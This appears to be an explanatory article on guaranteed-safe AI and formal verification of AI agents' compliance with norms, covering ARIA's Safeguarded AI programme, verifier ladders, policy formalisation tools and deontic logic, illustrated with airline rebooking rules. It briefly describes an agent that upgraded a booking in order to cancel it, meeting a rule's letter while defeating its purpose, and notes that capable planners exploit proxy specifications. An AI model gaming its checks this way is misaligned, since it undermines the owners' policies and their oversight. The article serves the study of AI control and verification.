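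A specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an accident. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and its result may be a range. The system qualifies if the number, or the whole range, lies within a permissible set.

### From a proposed rebooking to a verdict

The rule "Do not leave a passenger stranded overnight" shows how the parts work together. Suppose a passenger asks for a cheaper ticket, and the airline's agent proposes replacing a direct flight with two shorter ones, the second being the last flight of the evening.

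The specification needs a baseline, because some passengers will get stranded whatever the agent does. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a British research programme, compares the AI's action with doing nothing. If the airline tolerates a risk of up to 5%, its version would be

P(stranded with the change ∧ not stranded without it) < 0.05

Dalrymple's own example covers harm to anybody at all and sets the limit at one in ten thousand.

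The world model describes how the evening might go. Suppose the direct flight is certain to arrive, and the first of the two shorter flights lands too late for the connection on 2% of clear evenings and 4% of foggy ones. Nobody has a forecast for the day of travel, so the model keeps a separate distribution for each kind of weather and assigns no probability to either kind. The verifier calculates the probability of a missed connection under both distributions and returns the range from 2% to 4%. The whole range is below 5%, so the agent may go ahead.

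If the figure for fog were 8%, part of the range would exceed the limit and the verifier would reject the change, even though it would be acceptable on a clear evening. If the agent had proposed only to change the passenger's seat, the verifier could return a proof. Seats don't affect arrival in this model, so the probability that the change would cause the passenger to be stranded is exactly zero.

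After a refusal, the agent can propose something else or a simpler system can take over. In one design that Dalrymple describes, before every action the verifier must certify that a backup controller could very likely still return the system to a safe state afterwards. If the certification fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, and the certificate from the previous step shows that it can very likely recover. At the airline, the backup might keep the existing booking and transfer the passenger to a human.

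If the model's author forgot that the airline sometimes cancels the last flight, the true risk may exceed 5% and the calculation won't show it. The definition therefore requires the model to cover all relevant effects. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system during operation for signs that the model is inaccurate.

With the do-nothing baseline, an agent that never acts meets the specification, as it would meet Soteria's. An agent that fails to help a passenger whose direct flight has been cancelled also meets it, since that passenger would have been stranded anyway. The designers therefore need a separate specification for doing the job well, which Dalrymple's plan includes.

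### Ladders for the three components

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety each would provide if people managed to build it, regardless of how feasible it is. Each column in the table below is a separate ranking, so levels in the same row are not equivalent.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, with assumptions implicit in the training data | none | no quantitative guarantee |
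| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | human judges' intuitions | ad hoc tests |
| 2 | a learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | natural language that a black-box AI interprets | standardised tests |
| 3 | causal models that human experts have fully audited | hand-written formulas for limited properties | tests that fill a template with random scenarios |
| 4 | models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | logic with neural components that recognise human concepts | black-box fuzzing |
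| 5 | none, because the specification must hold in every possible world | formulas that AI writes and people audit in full | white-box fuzzing |
| 6 | | hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | a search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | everything humans might want, in all contexts | the same search, combined with white-box fuzzing |
| 8 | | | the same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
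| 9 | | | a sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

A black-box simulator may predict well, but nobody can inspect its assumptions, and learned models are prone to confident mistakes in new situations. A causal model specifies which variables influence which, so experts can examine it piece by piece and calculate what an intervention would change. At level 4, a proof shows that the model over-approximates the physical system. Level 5 resembles level 0, except that its guarantees depend on no assumptions, whereas a level 0 system depends on unstated ones. A level 5 guarantee can hardly concern outcomes, because almost any action turns out badly in some possible world.

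Designers can mix levels within one system, for example by modelling sensors rigorously and social behaviour more loosely. To model human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check the specification against each one.

In fuzzing, one of the methods on the verifier ladder, an automated tool feeds inputs to the system and uses the responses to choose new inputs that are more likely to make it fail. White-box fuzzing also uses the system's internal states. Level 9 includes formal proof, which establishes that the probability of failure is zero relative to the model. Level 10 adds little for formal proofs, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a long proof, and people need to understand only that program.

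Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. Their definition is slightly broader, since it also includes the asymptotic guarantees that levels 6 and 7 provide. But someone who stops a level 6 verifier after a week doesn't know how much it has left to cover.

The definition also limits the other two components, the specification and the world model. The specification must be mathematical, which rules out intuitions and plain natural language. At level 0, there is no explicit world model for the verifier to use, and a black-box simulator fits poorly with the requirement that people be able to audit or monitor the world model.

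### Where the norm checkers stand

Most parts of the norm checkers of 2025 and 2026 fit naturally on these ladders, although Dalrymple and colleagues drew up the ladders before the checkers appeared.

| Work | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, before the run | about 3 | 3 | 9, for the plan |
| He and colleagues, during the run | 5, for the record of calls | 3 | 9, for norms that blocking can enforce |
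| Winston and colleagues | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Ramani and colleagues | 2 at most | about 3 | 9, for runs of the length searched |
| Yang and colleagues | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Soteria's tool contracts are closest to the audited models of level 3 because humans corrected them, although they contain no probabilities. Level 4 would require at least a proof that the contracts match the real tools, whereas He and colleagues assume that they match. The airline formulas cover limited properties, so they belong at level 3 of the specification ladder. Their mix of machine drafting and human audit resembles level 5, but they cover only one company's policy. A successful Dafny proof reaches level 9, but only for the plan, not for what the agent then does.

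Soteria's monitor guarantees that the flown-status check comes before any cancellation. This holds in every possible world, including one in which the flown-status tool always returns the wrong answer, so the monitor belongs at level 5 if we read the ladder literally. It ranks that high because the guarantee is narrow and covers only the record of calls, not the passenger's actual situation. If we read the norm as "cancel only if no flight has been flown", the guarantee also depends on the tool being right, and the monitor no longer qualifies for level 5.

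**Constraints on single calls.** Winston and colleagues' Z3 system gets its facts from a language model, so its assumptions about the world are hidden inside that model. The policy is a logical formula, and a neural network connects its terms to the customer's situation, as at level 4 of the specification ladder. That is one level above Soteria, even though Soteria takes its facts from tool results, which are usually more reliable. The verifier stays at level 0 because a pass shows only consistency with the policy and doesn't bound the chance of a violation.

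**Plans as Kripke structures.** Nobody audits GPT-5's model of the world or tests it against a human-made one, and the formula covers only one limited property. NuSMV ranks near the top of guaranteed-safe AI's scale for verifiers, and its search is exact for that model and formula, but it can't make up for errors in either.

RepV uses a trained network to judge a new plan, without running a world model, and a language model interprets the rule in English. The probability RepV reports comes from a fixed calibration set, so the method most resembles a standardised test.

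Norm checkers have thus already reached the verifier levels that Dalrymple and colleagues require. But even Soteria differs from GS AI in what it guarantees. An airline's cancellation policy does not state which risks society will accept, and the contracts cover nothing that happens to a passenger after the database changes.

### Physics, learned theories and a gatekeeper

Dalrymple and colleagues wrote their definition to cover several research agendas, which differ most in where the world model comes from.

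Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed provably compliant systems in 2023. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the world models in this proposal would be formally verified abstractions of the laws of physics. A full physical model of anything large would take far too much computation, so designers would build the world models in layers, much as scientists treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms.

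The proofs would cover hardware too, since attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips. Designers would start with simple parts, such as sensors, memory devices and processors, and prove that each meets its specification and reveals any tampering. They would then combine these parts into larger systems whose proofs build on those for the parts. Where possible, they would replace neural networks with ordinary software, which is easier to verify, either by having an AI write it or by extracting the algorithm a network has learned. Early products could include AI chips that provably work only in certain places or for a limited time.

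Even this version would need data about our particular world as well as the laws of physics. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from those laws.

Yoshua Bengio's version begins with data. It uses Bayesian inference to estimate

P(T | D)

the probability of a theory *T* about the world given the data *D*. The result is a distribution over many theories instead of one best guess, so a verifier can take into account every theory that remains plausible. Exact Bayesian inference is usually intractable. Bengio would therefore train a large neural network to sample theories in approximately the right proportions, and more training should bring it closer to the true distribution. To keep the theories open to inspection, the training could favour those that survive translation into natural language and back. Dalrymple and colleagues place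 this approach at level 2, or at level 4 if the theories pass further checks.

The gatekeeper is Dalrymple's own version and relies more on human audit. Language models of roughly human ability would help experts write a mathematical model of, say, a power grid and a specification of safe operation. People would review every change, as programmers review changes to software. A second AI, possibly far more capable than any human, would then search for a proof that the grid's controller is safe. Nobody would have to trust this AI, because it would have to record its proof in a certificate that a simple, formally verified program can check. A third process would train the controller, aiming to make it easy to verify.

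The certificate would have to establish that

for every C in I: P(unsafe trajectory | C) ≤ p

where *I* is an infinite family of plausible starting conditions and *p* is the accepted level of risk. Dalrymple contrasts this with the usual evaluation of a language model, which covers only a finite list of questions.

Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would also change the incentives of AI developers and states. In a simplified game-theoretic model, they can agree to use frontier AI only inside such safeguards, provided that doing so brings the risk down to an acceptable level in less than 15 years and yields more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime.

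### The British programme and its change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government agency that funds ambitious research, backed the gatekeeper programme with £59 million, and work began in mid-2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 funded theory projects, in fields from category theory to probabilistic programming. ARIA asked the project leaders for a single dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI systems would write world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. Nine more teams worked on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

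The machine-learning strand was supposed to connect the two by training AI systems to build the models, find the proofs and produce verifiable controllers. ARIA planned to grant £18 million to one organisation for all of this work, with applications due by 1 October 2025. It then cancelled the strand without awarding the grant.

Dalrymple explained the decision in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview that ARIA published on 28 November 2025. Over the previous year, every new frontier model had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable, since many of the abilities it was meant to develop would probably soon arrive anyway. Dalrymple also thought ARIA would more likely than not have rejected all the applicants.

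Next, ARIA turned the applications strand to cybersecurity and dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids, according to the overview in its *Safeguarded AI*. The original purpose had been to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying powerful AI than a general-purpose chat interface. That plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, an assumption ARIA concluded had proved false. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, took over as director.

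Ammann's new thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million to building an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to write and check formal models, specifications and proofs. Ammann describes timely international consensus on gatekeepers as "less likely" and makes society's resilience the new goal. The programme would help protect the systems that powerful AI might attack, and would no longer try to persuade everyone to put such AI behind a gatekeeper.

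Like the original design, the new thesis allows for specifications that compare harm with a do-nothing baseline, and for certified combinations of a main controller, a monitor and a backup. Ammann also argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the toolkit helps people write and audit them. It is unclear how far the plan depends on AI models remaining "reasonably steerable through 2030".

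ARIA argues that cybersecurity is an urgent place to start because attackers have a structural advantage, since defenders must secure every entry point and an attacker needs only one. There is also a precedent in HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, whose formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Proof on that scale used to take enormous effort, which AI might now reduce. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay that sets out ARIA's reasoning, compares the possible effort to the one that prepared computers for the year 2000. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices.

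Results from outside ARIA support Dalrymple's forecast that AI would learn to write such proofs without ARIA's help. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported such proofs for the code behind the messaging service Signal.

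The turn to cybersecurity changes what GS AI's proofs are about. A gatekeeper would certify an AI system that acts in the physical world, whereas most of the new work certifies software, which AI may have written. The world model then mostly describes how the computer behaves and what an attacker can do. Engineers understand both far better than they understand a power grid with unpredictable customers. ARIA says it made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, so the change is not evidence that modelling the physical world failed. But it delays the demonstration that would have shown whether such modelling can succeed.

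The earlier application projects are continuing to their planned end. ARIA highlights one on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses for safeguarded AI, and is now working with industrial partners to build and test systems. This is useful groundwork, but the results ARIA describes do not yet include a controller with a proven bound on harm. Ammann has left open whether to invite another round of applications in 2027, the programme's final year.

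## Turning written rules and ideas of safety into formulas

A pharmaceutical supply chain and an airline's customer service need very different world models, but in both cases someone has to write the property *P* before a verifier can start. If every record the agent reads is true and every tool does what its contract states, but an agent that satisfies *P* can still do something its owner would reject, the error is in *P* rather than in the assumptions about the world.

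Someone writing a norm checker usually starts from a text, such as a refund policy or a statute, that somebody has the authority to interpret or change, whereas someone writing a GS AI specification may have only a concept, such as harm. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), an article about AI-written software, makes a similar distinction between autoformalisation, which translates a complete text into logic, and intent formalisation, which turns an incomplete request into properties that a computer can check. In Lahiri's example, a user asks for duplicates to be removed from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, and only the user can say whether to keep one 2 or drop both.

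### Errors between a clause and its formula

Even with a complete text, translation can fail in several ways. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, had language models formalise part of Australia's consumer code for telecommunications. One clause lets a supplier close a complaint only if the consumer consents or the supplier has complied with one of three other clauses. One draft contained four permissions, the first of which was

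complaint ∧ consent ⇒ [P] close

where [P] marks a permission. All four were correct, but the draft lacked the general rule

complaint ⇒ [O] ¬close

where [O] marks an obligation. In a system that allows whatever no rule forbids, the supplier could then close any complaint at will. Another draft turned the permission into an obligation, so that the supplier would have had to close every complaint as soon as the consumer consented. Other drafts joined conditions with "and" where the code has "or".

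Better instructions got rid of the confusion between permission and obligation, but whole rules were still harder to get right. The best configurations correctly reproduced both the conditions and the conclusion of 36 of the 52 rules that experts had written. Some of the mismatches came from the experts' own mistakes. Their version left out a duty towards customers who ask for urgent treatment, which is in the code and which some of the models had included.

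Experts also disagree with one another. Horner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which three experienced coders formalised the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. Working independently, they agreed on the meaning of about 3% of the rules. After they settled on a common vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. Every encoding is an interpretation, and only a court can give an authoritative one, which it does only for provisions that a case depends on. Company policies are easier in this respect because the company can decide what they mean.

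Open-textured words such as "reasonable" and "promptly" cause a different problem, because rule-writers deliberately left their boundaries to later judgement. One could replace "promptly" with a number, such as 24 hours. A solver can check that, but the number settles a question that the rule left open, and it makes a reply after 25 hours a violation even on a public holiday. Alternatively, one could keep a predicate prompt(x) in the formula and let a person or a language model decide each case, but the proof would then establish nothing about what counts as prompt.

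Plain wording can be ambiguous too. The Irish airline Ryanair's policy offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether passengers who flew anyway qualify. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* describes a way to bring out such ambiguities, which is to produce several encodings of the same sentence and have a solver test whether they are equivalent. That 2026 paper applies the idea to software requirements, but it carries over to the refund rule, which has two natural encodings:

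delay ≥ 5 → refund

delay ≥ 5 ∧ ¬travelled → refund

A solver could find a case where two formulas for the same rule give different results, such as a passenger who was six hours late and took the flight. The airline's policy team can decide that case without reading any logic.

### Exceptions and conflicting rules

The Ryanair example comes from An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a paper whose first version dates from November 2025. It describes Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), an Amazon Web Services product that checks a chatbot's answers against a formalised policy. The airline's document begins by stating that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Further down, it lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to let board. ARc's automatic translation treated both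 as strict rules:

operated ∧ ¬travelled → ¬refund

denied boarding → refund

For a passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that operated, these rules imply both a refund and no refund. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a checker that didn't test for contradictions could prove either answer. ARc tests for them first, labels this case "impossible", and returns the two rules responsible.

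The simplest repair is to add "and not denied boarding" to the conditions of the first rule, but someone then has to edit it for every new exception. Defeasible deontic logic, which Horner and colleagues use, keeps both rules and adds a superiority relation that specifies which rule prevails when two conflict. To establish a conclusion, the reasoner finds a rule that supports it and then checks every applicable rule that supports the opposite. The conclusion stands only if a superior rule defeats each opposing rule.

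Somebody still has to decide which rule is superior, which is harder when the rules come from different authorities. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, consider a company that forbids all exports of regulated data but lets its compliance office approve exceptions. Their system, AgenticRei, uses a separate rule to give the approval priority over the ban, and a higher authority can govern that rule in turn. The policy also names the office whose approval counts, so an agent can't get past the ban with a credential from somebody else. Simpler policy engines often apply whichever rule is listed first, so the outcome may depend on an arbitrary order.

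### Duties that begin with a breach

Some norms apply only after an agent has broken another norm. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose an airline forbids its agent to cancel a booking without the customer's confirmation, and requires the agent to own up if it does so anyway. Let *c* stand for "the agent cancels without confirmation" and *n* for "the agent tells the customer about the unconfirmed cancellation". A plain translation with the "always" operator is

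G ¬c ∧ G(c → F n)

The table shows how the formula and its two halves come out for three runs.

| Run | G ¬c | G(c → F n) | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never cancels without confirmation | true | true | true |
| It does so once and tells the customer | false | true | false |
| It does so once and stays silent | false | false | false |

The whole formula is false for both the honest agent and the silent one. Once the agent has made the mistake, nothing it does later can make the formula true, so a planner that accepts only conforming plans will find none. The formula therefore gives the agent no reason to follow the second norm when that norm applies. Keeping only the second half would be worse, because an agent could then cancel whatever it liked as long as it reported each cancellation. A better design evaluates the halves separately and ranks them, so that the agent must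 satisfy the first if it can and must still satisfy the second after a breach.

A monitor that blocks unconfirmed cancellations makes such breaches rarer but can't rule them out, since the confirmation may have come from the customer's former partner.

Standard deontic logic has trouble with the same example. The norms and the breach give three premises:

OB ¬c

c → OB n

c

The last two yield OB n, so the agent must tell the customer. But the agent can report an unconfirmed cancellation only if there was one, so ¬c implies ¬n. In standard deontic logic, whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory, so OB ¬c implies OB ¬n. The agent has a duty to tell the customer and a duty not to, and the axiom against conflicting obligations makes the premises inconsistent. *PolicyKG* (2026), a system that translates institutions' policies into first-order logic with deontic operators,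 adopts the standard axioms, so a policy with a similar pair of norms could cause the same contradiction. Defeasible deontic logic handles such pairs with compensatory obligations, which take effect when an agent violates another obligation.

When an agent installs software on a company machine, AgenticRei's policy engine permits the installation and attaches a duty to notify the head of information security. A separate component records the duty with a deadline and raises an alarm if the agent misses it. The policy language also has dispensations, which release an agent from a duty in stated circumstances. Joshi and colleagues argue that industry policy languages such as Rego and Cedar cannot express such requirements because they only allow or deny actions. They concede that a Rego author can write a separate rule to check whether the notification happened, so the real advantage is that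 AgenticRei tracks the duty automatically. The evidence so far consists of worked examples and a prototype that decides in under 10 milliseconds. Joshi and colleagues report no test of whether agents fulfil their duties.

Two other systems from 2026 show the benefits and limits of the choice of language. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses AOPL, a language that states permissions and obligations inside a formal description of actions and their effects. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks tool calls with a procedure that its developers have proved correct in the proof assistant Lean, but its guarantee is relative to the formal policy that people reviewed. If that policy lacks a clause, the procedure will enforce the incomplete version.

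### How well language models formalise rules

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks about US federal tax, airline baggage fees, US immigration appeals and state housing law, which accounts for 85% of them. Each task gives a model the relevant rules, the facts of a case and a question, such as how much tax a person owes. The model either answers directly or writes a program that an interpreter runs to compute the answer. The program is in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of logical facts and rules. The facts of each case are assumed to be true, so the results don't depend on whether records match the world.

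Dou and colleagues ran eight general-purpose models on a hard subset. Each model wrote Prolog both with and without worked examples in its prompt, and the table gives the best result by any of them. The two fee and tax calculations are scored by accuracy, and the yes-or-no questions by an F1 score averaged over both answers.

| Hard tasks | Number | Best direct answer | Best with Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|
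| Tax owed | 35 | 41.2 | 44.4 |
| Baggage fees | 80 | 37.8 | 90.8 |
| Tax, yes or no | 30 | 70.0 | 52.7 |
| Immigration appeals | 28 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Housing law | 78 | 32.1 | 46.8 |

Formalising helped a lot with baggage fees, where the rules are the same in every case and the models had examples to copy. Without examples, the best model's score on those tasks fell from 90.8% to 18.5%. On immigration appeals and the yes-or-no tax questions, the best direct answers beat the best programs. The samples are small, though, and the 95% confidence interval for the top score on tax owed is about 29% to 60%.

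Many wrong answers came from programs that ran without an error message, so the fact that a program runs is weak evidence of a correct translation. Dou and colleagues also examined the cases that three of the strongest models failed on every attempt. In housing law, more than 90% of these failures came from applying the wrong rule. For tax owed, the most common failure was applying the right rule to the wrong facts, such as an incorrect filing status. For baggage fees, most failures were numerical errors.

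The eight models date from 2025, and some scores have since risen. In *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), models could search the statute as a file and run code instead of reading everything in one prompt. On the hard tax calculations, GPT-5.2 improved from 30% to 60%, and the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B reached 77%. The much smaller Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%. These scores measure correct answers, but a norm checker needs formulas that are also correct for cases nobody has asked about yet.

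ARc is closer to that use, because it formalises a policy once and then applies it to many answers. It splits the document into passages, has a language model translate each one into variables and rules, and merges the results into a policy model *M*. To check an answer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into a premise *P* and a conclusion *C*, and a solver tests whether the translations mean the same. By default, ARc approves the answer only if all three agree and

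M ∧ P ⊨ C

so the policy and the premise together must prove the conclusion. If the conclusion is only consistent with them, ARc withholds approval and shows one scenario in which the answer is right and one in which it is wrong. The Z3 checker that Winston and colleagues built for tool calls lets such cases through.

An and colleagues tested ARc on 563 question-and-answer pairs, three times each, with policy models that nobody had reviewed. They report a soundness of 99.4%, meaning the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, rather than soundness in the logical sense. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%, and ARc approved only 14.9% of the correct answers. Of its 179 approvals, 10 (5.6%) were wrong. With one translation instead of three, ARc approved 28% of the correct answers but made 27 wrong approvals.

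An and colleagues spent several person-hours reviewing and correcting the model of Ryanair's refund policy, clarifying ambiguities and adding missing exceptions. On 62 test items, these corrections reduced wrong approvals from two to none and raised the share of correct answers that ARc approved from 25% to 45.5%. Only about a third of the items were new to the reviewers, and only 18 of the 62 deserved rejection, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be above 10%. But the improvement fits what He and colleagues found when they had to correct Soteria's formulas by hand.

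*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a way to show reviewers which formalised rules to check. A language model translates a rule into logic, translates the formula back into English and formalises that English again. A solver then compares the two formulas. In tests on two Texas statutes, the rules that failed this comparison showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as those that passed. The method needs no expert answer key, but it can miss a misreading made in the first translation. If the model overlooks an exception there, both formulas will lack it and the solver will report that they match. A survey, *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), still classes checking a formula's meaning as an open challenge, because solvers cover only part of the problem and language models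 give no guarantee.

Lahiri suggests testing a specification as one would test a program, by checking that it accepts correct results and rejects deliberately altered ones. Such tests exposed a gap in a specification for finding the elements that two lists share, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the result to occur in both lists, with no repeats, so an empty result always satisfied it. Concrete examples also help people judge code. In a small study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84% when a tool asked them about examples on which candidate programs gave different results.

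### When no text defines safety

Someone who writes a GS AI specification for "do no harm" has no clause to translate. Dalrymple and colleagues point to work by Sander Beckers and co-authors, who define harm in terms of cause and effect. Roughly, an action harms a person if it causes an outcome *o* where an alternative action would have led to *o′*, and

u(o) < d and u(o) < u(o′)

Here *u* measures how good an outcome is for the person, and *d* is a default level the person can reasonably expect. If an airline agent could have given a passenger a free upgrade but didn't, the passenger is worse off than they would have been with the upgrade. But if the default is the seat the passenger paid for, the agent has not harmed them.

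Unlike a do-nothing baseline, the definition can also count an agent's failure to help a passenger whose flight has been cancelled as harm. The agent could have rebooked the passenger, and being stranded is worse than the default of travelling as booked. However, somebody has to choose the measure *u*, the default *d* and the set of alternatives, and reasonable people will choose differently. Some borderline cases of harm will also remain controversial whatever numbers are chosen.

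A common workaround is to use a proxy, something easier to measure that usually goes along with the concept. For "not stranded overnight", the proxy might be "holds a confirmed ticket for this evening". The two nearly always coincide in normal operation, but an agent that searches hard for plans that satisfy the proxy may book passengers on a connection they have no chance of catching. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful once somebody optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate if the system it constrains is good at planning. They also require that the system be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep pursuing a higher score.

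Norm checkers have the same problem on a smaller scale. When the agent upgraded a reservation to business class in order to cancel it, it met the formal condition for cancelling but defeated the condition's purpose.

Instead of choosing a proxy by hand, designers can learn the concept from examples. The formula stays in logic, but a neural network decides one of its predicates:

∀x. vulnerable(x) ∧ stranded(x) → F hotel(x)

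The requirement is that every stranded vulnerable passenger eventually receives a hotel room, and a network trained on past cases determines who is vulnerable. A verifier can then prove things about passengers the network classifies as vulnerable. If the network overlooks an elderly passenger who booked online, the proof doesn't cover that passenger. Learning a whole measure of human preferences from data is even harder, because many measures can fit the same choices, and more data may not reveal which is right.

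Conservative specifications avoid some of these difficulties by ruling out more than necessary. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the programme by Nora Ammann, gives an example from biology. Predicting exactly how a virus will affect a person is hopeless, but one could test whether any of its proteins can help it enter a human cell, and forbid the synthesis of DNA that codes for such proteins. The rule would also block some useful gene therapies, but it could be written using a definition of cell entry, which biologists can supply, instead of a definition of harm.

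### Whether a formula can capture what people intend

Critics of GS AI object that no formal specification will fully capture what people mean by safety, and that a capable AI system will exploit the difference. Ammann accepts that this gap exists but gives several reasons why GS AI could still work.

The main one is that GS AI doesn't have to formalise everything people value. A specification can mark out the states that a particular system must stay out of, while a separate one describes the job. For a controller that has to restore power to a district without overloading any line, the combined requirement is

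¬overload U restored

This is called a reach-avoid problem because the system must reach one set of states while avoiding another. When even the safe region is hard to describe, it may be enough to verify that a backup controller can recover the system, but someone still has to define the state the backup returns to.

Ammann also expects AI tools to help by finding surprising consequences of a draft specification. Finally, most other approaches to AI safety face the same gap, and with GS AI the choice is at least written down where anyone can examine it. When a company instead trains a model on written principles, it is much less clear how those principles will affect the model's behaviour. However, Ammann does not consider GS AI promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety.

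This defence works better for norm checking than for GS AI, the programme it was written for. An airline's policy already consists largely of things to avoid in stated circumstances, so an auditor can compare each formula with its clause. When the two differ, the airline can decide which one to change. A GS AI specification for a power grid can be checked in a similar way, because engineers already work with limits on what a line can carry. For a system that must not harm anyone by any route, auditors can read the formula but have nothing authoritative to compare it with, so two of them may disagree about the default level *d* without either having made a mistake.

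Norm checking has this advantage because it guarantees less. Its formulas are only meant to match a written text, so if the airline's policy has no provision for a child travelling alone whose connection is cancelled, a perfect translation won't have one either.

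## What each kind of norm assumes about the world

Even a perfect translation of an airline's policy gives the verifier only the property *P*. To prove that an agent obeys the policy, the verifier also needs premises about the world, and some norms require far more of them than others. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a verifier can't check outcomes without a world model. Suppose two passengers ask for the same rebooking on different evenings, and the agent makes the same calls and receives the same results both times. One passenger catches the connection, but fog strands the other in the terminal overnight. A checker that has access only to calls and results must return the same verdict for both runs, so it can't enforce "Do not leave a passenger stranded overnight".

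Let τ be the trace of calls and results so far, *w* the present state of the world, and *w*⁺ what happens later. We can then sort norms by what they depend on:

conduct norm: N(τ)

state norm: N(τ, w)

outcome norm: N(τ, w, w⁺)

The checker has τ in full. It learns about *w* only through reports, such as tool results, and it has to predict *w*⁺.

### Three airline norms

"Check the flight status before cancelling" is a conduct norm. The verifier needs a correct record of which calls the agent made, in what order and on which booking. That record can be wrong if, for example, the airline adds a tool that merges two bookings and cancels one, because the log will list the cancellation under another name. A stale database does not invalidate the proof, because the agent still checked before cancelling, even if the status it received was wrong.

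"Cancel only if no flight has been flown" is a state norm, because it depends on what the passenger has actually done. He and colleagues use a single formula for this norm and the previous one. It requires an earlier status check that returned "true", so strictly it is a norm about reports. To get from a report at time *t′* to the passenger's situation at the time of cancellation, *t*, we need two more premises:

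report(t′) = "not flown" ⇒ ¬flown(t′)

¬flown(t′) ⇒ ¬flown(t)

The first premise is that the tool is accurate, which is false if its database is stale. The second is that nothing relevant changes between the check and the cancellation. This premise fails if the passenger boards while the agent is waiting for a reply in the chat, even if the database was correct when the agent checked it. Soteria's monitor would miss both failures because the tool's postcondition constrains only its inputs and result, so a mistaken "true" still passes.

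"Do not leave a passenger stranded overnight" is an outcome norm, so the verifier has to model the rest of the evening. A stale database can invalidate this proof too, for example if the last flight has sold out since the record was updated. Even if the database is accurate, the proof can fail because the database can't show whether fog will disrupt flights that night. A monitor is also less effective here. It can enforce the other two norms by blocking calls, but if the airline has cancelled a passenger's flight, blocking every call may leave that passenger stranded.

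| | Check the status before cancelling | Cancel only if no flight has been flown | Do not leave a passenger stranded overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of norm | conduct | state | outcome |
| What the verifier must model | calls, their order and the bookings they concern | also how reports relate to the passenger's real situation | also flights, weather, hotels and people's behaviour that evening |
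| What could be false | the log misses a cancellation or confuses two bookings | the report is wrong, or goes out of date before the cancellation | the forecast is wrong, or the model omits a cause |
| Does the proof survive a stale database? | yes | only as a proof about reports | not if the plan relied on the stale entry |

### What ought to be done and what ought to be the case

Deontic logicians have long separated duties to act, such as "the agent ought to check the status", from statements about how things should be, such as "it ought to be the case that nobody is stranded". The second example names no agent or act. Von Wright's system of 1951 applied its operators to kinds of act, while standard deontic logic applies them to propositions, which can describe acts or situations. Both readings still appear in recent work, such as *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement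 Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025), which describes norms as indicating "ideal actions or states". The airline's conduct norm is a duty to act, and its outcome norm concerns how things should be. Its state norm is mixed, because it regulates an act but makes permission depend on a fact.

A duty to act is easy to turn into a requirement on states that a verifier can check. The log is part of the world, so one can require that it contain a status check before any cancellation. The reverse is much harder, because turning "nobody ought to be stranded" into instructions for an agent requires predicting which actions would leave people stranded.

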